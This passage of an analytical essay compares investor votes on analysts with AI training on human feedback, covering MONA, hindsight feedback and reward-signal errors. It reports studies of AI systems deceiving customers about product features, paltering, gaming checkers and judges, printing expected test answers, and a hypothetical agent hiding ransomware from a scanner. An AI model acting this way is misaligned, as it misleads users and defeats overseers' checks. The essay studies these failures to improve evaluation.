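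The researchers also measured the customer's true benefit, which was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would get 0.77.

The table gives the results for a small Llama model, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

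| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average benefit of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought an unsuitable product. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

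Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a newer Llama model on 200 people, who picked from preset questions and read answers the chatbots had written in advance. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
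| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost equal, so nobody could tell from them that one chatbot was misleading people. These customers had no way to check an answer, whereas Wen and colleagues' raters had too little time to check.

The method can work even with an inaccurate simulator, as long as the simulator isn't given the conversation. The chatbot then can't improve its rating by exaggerating, because a false claim about a television doesn't change the simulator's output about that television. This is probably why the chatbot's own small model worked nearly as well as the larger one as a simulator.

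### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent would be unlikely to learn Move 37, because the overseer wouldn't see the point of it. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states more generally that an agent that maximises rewards for the process is sure to get the best final outcome only if no worse action scores as high as the best one. Human overseers will often fail to meet this condition on tasks they don't fully understand.

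The loss in performance may still be acceptable. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals the result an expert would expect to get from that point on, the agent does at least as well as the expert. This is because the agent can choose, at each step, the action that would leave the expert in the best position. MONA can therefore improve on imitating people, though usually by less than unrestricted training would.

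MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that just prints the expected answers. The shopping assistant's lie about a television is also a single step, and the overseer would be a customer who can't see the features. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent still has a reason to manipulate its overseer. They thought better monitoring was enough for the models of early 2025 and didn't recommend MONA for them.

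### What hindsight can miss

A simulation may reveal too little for raters to recognize bad advice. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $950 dishwasher as the only suitable option, although another with adjustable racks cost $770. The simulator told customers only about the product they had bought, so this customer would have had no reason to complain. Showing raters the features of every product would expose the omission, but people seeking advice in real life rarely have a complete list of alternatives.

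The chatbot had gone from making a false claim about a feature to misleading the customer more subtly. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a follow-up that also used the shopping data, found that RLHF made models significantly more indifferent to the truth. The forms of indifference it measured included paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true.

Hindsight feedback can also reward luck. Suppose safe advice always gains $100, while risky advice gains $200 with 60% probability and loses $500 otherwise. The risky advice loses $80 on average, but a rater who sees one simulated outcome of each will prefer it 60% of the time. A vote records which outcome was better but not by how much, so a reward model trained on many such votes will score the risky advice higher. Showing raters many simulated outcomes at once would reduce this problem. The problem hardly arises in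 the shopping task, because whether a television has 8K resolution doesn't depend on chance.

The simulation must also run long enough for the harm to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N periods distorts a comparison between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight of each period relative to the one before and R is the range of possible benefit in one period. With γ at 0.9 and R at 1, the distortion could be as large as 3.1 points after 10 periods but only 0.05 after 50. A simulator's forecasts usually get worse over longer periods, however, and the formula doesn't account for this.

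*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for collecting users' judgements over time, because a rating given during a conversation can mislead when the consequences come later. The ratings would then reflect real experience instead of a simulator's predictions, but developers would have to wait for them, and real users would suffer from the bad advice.

### Replies and later experiments

Farquhar and colleagues replied to Liang and colleagues' proposal. They accept that hindsight feedback addresses sycophancy, which takes a single step, but argue that it can bring back multi-step cheating, as happened with the frozen model in the loan task. For future systems more capable than people, they consider it safer to judge steps in advance and use other methods against single-step cheating.

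This objection depends on the outcome measure being flawed. In the loan task, a decision based on nationality counted as correct, so checking outcomes rewarded what the researchers wanted to prevent. In the shopping task, the outcome was a fact the customer cared about. The loan result is therefore a good reason to distrust hindsight feedback when the outcome measure is flawed, but it doesn't show that hindsight feedback would fail in the shopping task.

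In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two timings directly, using an AI judge instead of people. They trained a small Qwen model on household tasks in a text game and on a simulated shopping website. The model earned the usual reward for completing a task, plus a score from the judge for each action. The judge saw either the events up to that action or the whole episode, and was asked either whether the task would succeed or whether the action had helped. The table shows how often the trained models completed their tasks.

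| Judge's score | Household tasks | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Events so far: will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Events so far: did the action help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole episode: will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole episode: did the action help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

Hindsight feedback worked best, but only when the judge was asked the right question. If a judge that has seen a task succeed is asked whether the task succeeds, it will give every action a high score, useful or not, and those scores add little to the outcome reward. The results without a judge come from an earlier study, so comparisons with them are less exact.

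One household task shows what a judge can miss in advance. The agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, but it put the mug away cold and had to take it out again. When the judge had seen only the events so far, it scored this mistake 0.79 and the later step of opening the microwave 0.20. After seeing the whole episode, it scored them 0.60 and 0.76. A MONA overseer could make the same error. But the game defines success exactly, so the experiment doesn't test whether hindsight encourages the kind of cheating that MONA is meant to prevent.

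Heath tested MONA with imperfect overseers by training models to predict approval in the camera game. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed to finish the task. Heath used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that has barely learned to push boxes is also unlikely to have learned to block a camera, so the lack of cheating is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

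Researchers still disagree about whether to supervise the process or the outcome in mathematics, though mainly over which produces better reasoning. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) argues that rewarding only outcomes lets models take shortcuts, while rewarding steps can make reasoning needlessly long. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training on outcomes alone can improve a model's ability to check individual steps, although some models improved more steadily than others. For agents that do long tasks, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls outcome-only rewards a serious weakness and lists MONA among the remedies.

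### Which danger is greater

Hindsight feedback is the better choice when the greater danger is that raters will be misled by appearances, and MONA is better when the greater danger is that the optimiser will find harmful ways to get a good score. In the shop, the customer's ignorance is the greater danger because the conversation is short, the chatbot can do little except talk, and the outcome is easy to define.

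Farquhar and colleagues give an example of the opposite kind, in which a developer trains an agent to make money using a computer. The agent discovers that it can send ransomware, then learns to compress the malicious code so that a security scanner doesn't recognise it. A rater who sees only the profit will approve. An overseer who judges each step in advance has no reason to reward the compression, even if they don't suspect its purpose.

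Some tasks don't require a choice between the two. The customer only lacked a list of the products' features, so an overseer who had one could have caught the lie before the purchase. No such list exists for a question like whether to change careers, so a developer who trains a model to answer it must rely on either the rater's forecast or the simulator's.

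## What the analyst and AI cases share, and where they differ

In all nine cases, an adviser has limited time or training to divide among the parts of its work, and every score rewards some parts more than others. The table compares who judges, what they can know, and who suffers when the advice is wrong.

| Case | Who judges | What they can check | When the truth appears | Rewarded besides accuracy | Who bears the cost of errors |
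|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-America poll | Fund managers and their analysts | Service at once, forecasts later | After months or years | Access, service, perhaps persuasion | Funds and small investors |
| StarMine and The Wall Street Journal | A formula | Published forecasts and ratings | After a day to a year | Luck, timing, covering the right companies | Investors who follow lucky winners |
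| New Fortune | Chinese fund managers | Service at once, forecasts later | After months or years | Company visits, entertainment, probably optimism | Mostly investors without a vote |
| Chatbot arenas | Visitors to a website | Clarity, tone, some facts | Often never, for the voter | Length, bold text, varied vocabulary | People who choose a model by its rank |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT users | How the answer felt | Later, if at all | Agreement and flattery | The same users |
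| Mathematics and code | A program | The final answer or a set of tests | At once | Guessing, passing weak tests | People who rely on the answer |
| Resolved forecasts | A scoring rule | A probability against an event | Usually after days or weeks | Exaggeration, under some training methods | People who act on the forecast |
| Mixed rewards | A program and a second model | The answer, plus its style or reasoning | At once, for the checked part | Polish, when every answer is wrong | People who rely on the answer |
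| MONA and hindsight feedback | An overseer beforehand or a rater afterwards | Each step's promise or a simulated result | After the reward (MONA) or before it (hindsight) | Steps that look good, or harm the simulation misses | Users and customers |

People who are harmed by bad advice have a reason to judge it carefully, but this helps only if they can connect the harm to the advice. ChatGPT's users were the ones harmed by GPT-4o's flattery, but many presumably gave it a thumbs-up because the advice felt good when they clicked.

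### Effort follows the score

Economists have studied this as an incentive problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking. A builder paid a bonus for finishing on time may neglect courtesy and attention to detail. If those qualities are essential and compete with speed for the builder's time, the best contract can be a fixed wage, even though the customer can easily see when the work is finished.

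A small example with made-up numbers shows how this applies to advisers. An adviser puts effort x into accuracy and y into service, at a cost of x²/2 + y²/2. The client values the result at x + 0.3y. Votes measure 0.2x + 0.8y, because clients notice service more easily, while the outcome measures x alone. If votes have weight v and outcomes have weight w, the adviser's reward is

v × (0.2x + 0.8y) + w × x

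The adviser does best by raising each effort until a little more would cost as much as it earns, which gives x = 0.2v + w and y = 0.8v. The net value is the client's benefit minus the cost of the effort.

| Score | Accuracy effort | Service effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes alone, weight 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Votes alone, best weight (0.647) | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Outcomes alone, weight 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
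| Best mix (0.375 on votes, 0.925 on outcomes) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.545 |

Rewarding votes alone works badly even at the best weight, because it draws four times as much effort into service as into accuracy. The best mix still includes votes, because no other measure here reflects service. But votes are easy to overweight. With a weight of 1 on both measures, the net value is 0.40, less than with outcomes alone.

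The example assumes that more service doesn't make accuracy harder to achieve. If the two compete for time, rewarding accuracy also discourages service. Suppose there is an additional cost of 0.5xy, nobody can measure service, and the adviser would provide some of it unpaid. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the best weight on outcomes then falls from 1 to 0.85.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another. A bank could use a formula to combine forecasts and let its analysts concentrate on clients. Where performance is hard to measure, they recommend restricting what workers may do instead of relying on bonuses. China's 2019 ban on canvassing for votes was such a restriction.

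### When votes reward persuasion

Now suppose y is persuasion that harms the client, so that the client values the result at x − 0.3y. The earlier best mix produces the same efforts, but its net value falls from 0.545 to 0.365, while outcomes alone still give 0.50. Votes should no longer get any positive weight. Each unit of weight on votes raises accuracy by 0.2, which adds 0.2 to the client's value, but it also raises persuasion by 0.8, which subtracts 0.24. The client's value therefore falls by 0.04, even before the extra effort is counted.

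The votes are identical in both versions of the example, so a developer who sees that users prefer bold text, or a bank that sees that clients like a confident analyst, can't work out the right weight from votes alone. They also need evidence about whether the bold text or the confidence helps the people who voted for it.

Sales figures can have the same weakness. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) describes how the American retailer Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profits on repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary work, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992. The profits were an objective measure, but they depended on the approval of customers who couldn't tell whether their cars needed the repairs.

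### What noise in the outcome changes

So far the outcome has been a perfect measure of accuracy. In practice an analyst's results depend partly on luck, and most people dislike having their pay depend on luck, so an employer must pay them extra to accept it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's simplest case, with the costs used here, the best weight on a measure is

value of the task / (1 + r × σ²)

where r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the noise. If r × σ² is 1, the best weight on outcomes alone falls from 1 to 0.5. In the version of the example with useful service, the best mix becomes about 0.45 on outcomes and 0.52 on votes, assuming that the votes contain no noise.

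Noisy outcomes therefore strengthen the case for votes, but when each unit of persuasion harms the client by 0.3, votes should get no weight however noisy the outcome is. If the harm is only 0.1, they should get some weight once r × σ² exceeds about 0.67.

Noise may help explain why the bank that Groysberg and colleagues studied paid so little for good stock-picking. It is a weaker explanation for why pay was not linked to forecast accuracy, because earnings forecasts probably involve less luck.

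A language model doesn't need extra pay for taking risks, so noise has a different cost in training. For a checker that gives rewards of 1 or 0, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a simple measure of how much signal remains:

J = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of correct answers rejected

J is 1 minus the sum of a checker's two error rates, so a checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones has a J of 0.7. In this analysis, learning slows as random errors lower J, and it stops when J reaches 0. Below 0, the checker is worse than chance and training favours wrong answers.

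Experiments partly support this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed, which the theory doesn't predict. Random errors can also lower final accuracy if training stops after a fixed number of steps.

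### Errors that an adviser can exploit

Baker and colleagues build on a 1992 model by George Baker, in which the problem is a mismatch between the measure and value to the firm, rather than luck. The worker knows which actions will improve the measure and which will help the firm, and on some days effort raises the measure a lot without creating much value. Even if the measure is right on average, the best bonus is 1 / (1 + the variance of this mismatch). For example, if effort counts double on half of all days and not at all on the others, the variance is 1 and the best bonus is half what it would be for a perfect measure.

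The Wall Street Journal's one-day rule let analysts earn credit for raising a rating after the share price had already jumped.

In AI training, systematic scoring errors are usually more dangerous than random ones. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. In another study, stock openings could fool an AI judge, and about 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

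A flaw in the training signal matters only if the model comes across it often enough to be rewarded for it, and large training runs give it many chances. An analyst who follows ten companies would need more than 130,000 years of quarterly results to match the number of answers that DeepSeek scored while training R1-Zero. Although an analyst can spot a loophole by thinking about the rules, training can find one that nobody has thought of.

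### Repeat customers

Investors have an advantage over most people who rate AI answers, because they deal with the same analysts for years. Baker and colleagues show why this matters for rewards that no court can enforce, such as a bonus based on a manager's opinion. A firm has a reason to keep its promise only if the relationship is worth at least as much to it as the bonus. At an interest rate of 7% per period, a promised bonus of $100 is credible if keeping the relationship adds at least $7 to profit in every later period.

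Broker votes probably work in a similar way. The client decides how much to pay after the analyst has helped. If a client never rewards good service, the analyst may stop returning calls. Investors may also vote for access rationally, since they are buying it. Bryan Spillane, head of Americas equity research at BofA Securities, told Extel in 2025 that research was growing closer to the trading business, partly because of "how important corporate access is".

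Most votes on AI models come from much briefer encounters. In the French arena that Zilinskas and colleagues studied, about 89% of votes came after the person had sent only one message. Even researchers rarely show people the results of their decisions. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of AI-assisted decisions, only six of which gave participants feedback on outcomes.

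However, people may not learn from the results they see. The same paper notes that noisy or delayed feedback makes learning harder, and the feedback investors get is usually both. European analysts needed good recommendations to enter the poll but not to stay in it, which suggests that voters relied on reputation even when they had years of results to look at. Dealing with analysts repeatedly is therefore a better reason to trust investors' votes on service than on accuracy.

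Investors who vote on analysts can have conflicts of interest. A fund manager who needs Wells Fargo's help next month may find it awkward to refuse when the bank asks for five stars. Arena's anonymous votes are more independent than investors' votes, but often less informed.

Better forecasts from machines could weaken the relationship between investors and analysts. In Baker and colleagues' model, a nearly perfect objective measure makes informal bonuses impossible, because the firm can do well without them and so has little reason to pay them as promised. By analogy, clients who can get accurate forecasts cheaply elsewhere may have less reason to reward an analyst's help. But in the same model, if the objective measure is too poor to use alone, improving it can make the relationship more valuable and the firm's promises easier to keep.

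### How much more votes add

Collecting more opinions helps when people make different mistakes. Baker and colleagues give the example of a university that asks several professors to judge a candidate for promotion. A candidate can easily please one professor who cares only about teaching, but playing to the biases of a whole committee is harder. Adding judges works best if their biases are independent.

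In an arena, more votes therefore reduce the effect of individual carelessness, but not of a shared liking for long or heavily formatted answers.

AI judges seem to share even more of their errors. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading AI judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. Under the usual formula for equally correlated judges, this implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, a thousand judges would provide only about as much information as 2.3 independent votes. A developer would probably gain more from a different kind of check, such as running the code, than from a tenth judge.

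### Quitting, firing and retraining

An analyst who dislikes the incentives can leave, and one who makes very large errors may be fired. Analysts also bring habits and professional standards that their pay doesn't reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this by assuming people will do some work without a bonus, which is why a fixed wage can work in their model.

AI training has no direct equivalent of the checks on an analyst. Good habits from earlier training survive only to the extent that the new rewards don't change them or a penalty for drift preserves them. The developer also has to create any minimum standard of accuracy, for example by giving correctness strict priority over style. Withdrawing a model resembles firing an analyst, but it happens after training has shaped the model's behavior, and often after users have been exposed to it.

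On the other hand, developers can inspect a reward model before they use it. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI and propose a way to predict which qualities a model will overdo. For each quality, they calculate

λ × (weight in the score / value to the client) + (1 − λ)

where λ measures how strongly the score shapes the model's behaviour. They take a result above 1 to mean too much effort and a result below 1 to mean too little. With the votes in the example and λ at 0.8, accuracy gets 0.36 and useful service gets 2.33. Sycophancy would show up in the same way, if the reward model gave user satisfaction more weight than it deserved relative to factual accuracy.

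Nobody can examine a fund manager's preferences this precisely. But the developer still has to know what each quality is worth to users, and can't learn this from the reward model. Wang and Huang suggest asking experts or studying users, which brings back some of the difficulties of voting.

They also prove that, under their assumptions, some distortion is inevitable whenever a score leaves out a quality that matters. The distortion isn't always large. In the worked example with useful service, scoring by outcomes alone leaves out service and still achieves 0.50 of a possible 0.545. Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as AI agents get more tools, because developers must check how the tools work together as well as how each works alone, and the number of pairs rises from 45 with ten tools to 190 with 20.

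### Implications for evaluating AI by preference

The cases and the model suggest several ways to use votes better. These are inferences, and nobody has tested them together.

Arenas should report votes and correctness separately. Publishing rankings with and without a correction for style isn't enough, because both still come from votes. A separate score for correctness would let readers apply their own weights. In the worked example, someone who knows that a model scores 0.52 on votes and 1 on outcomes can calculate that its service effort is 0.4. Real scores are noisier, and nobody knows the exact formula behind people's votes, but readers would still learn more from separate scores than from a single combined one.

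Developers should use votes mainly for things users can judge. Someone who asks for a simpler explanation knows whether the new one is easier to follow, but may not know whether it is true. Asking about clarity and correctness separately would help, with a program or an expert judging correctness. This won't fully solve the problem, since people may think an answer is clear partly because it sounds confident.

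Some raters should also see outcomes before they vote. In Liang and colleagues' shopping study, users' immediate ratings of the chatbot trained with hindsight feedback were significantly correlated with how much they really benefited. The researchers found no significant correlation for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback. Immediate ratings may therefore be a reasonable guide to how much an honest adviser helps, but become a poor one after a developer trains on them.

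A developer could show outcomes to only a random sample of raters and compare their average rating with that of the other raters. In the shopping study, the average rating of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell by about 1.1 points once people knew the outcome. Given how much individual ratings varied, comparing two groups of 50 people would almost certainly reveal a gap that large, but reliably detecting a gap of 0.2 points would take well over 300 people in each group.

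Outcome-based scoring would be easiest for tasks with quick and clear results, such as buying a product, booking a ticket or fixing a program. For a decision such as whether to change careers, a developer could ask the same people again a year later but still wouldn't know how the other choice would have turned out.
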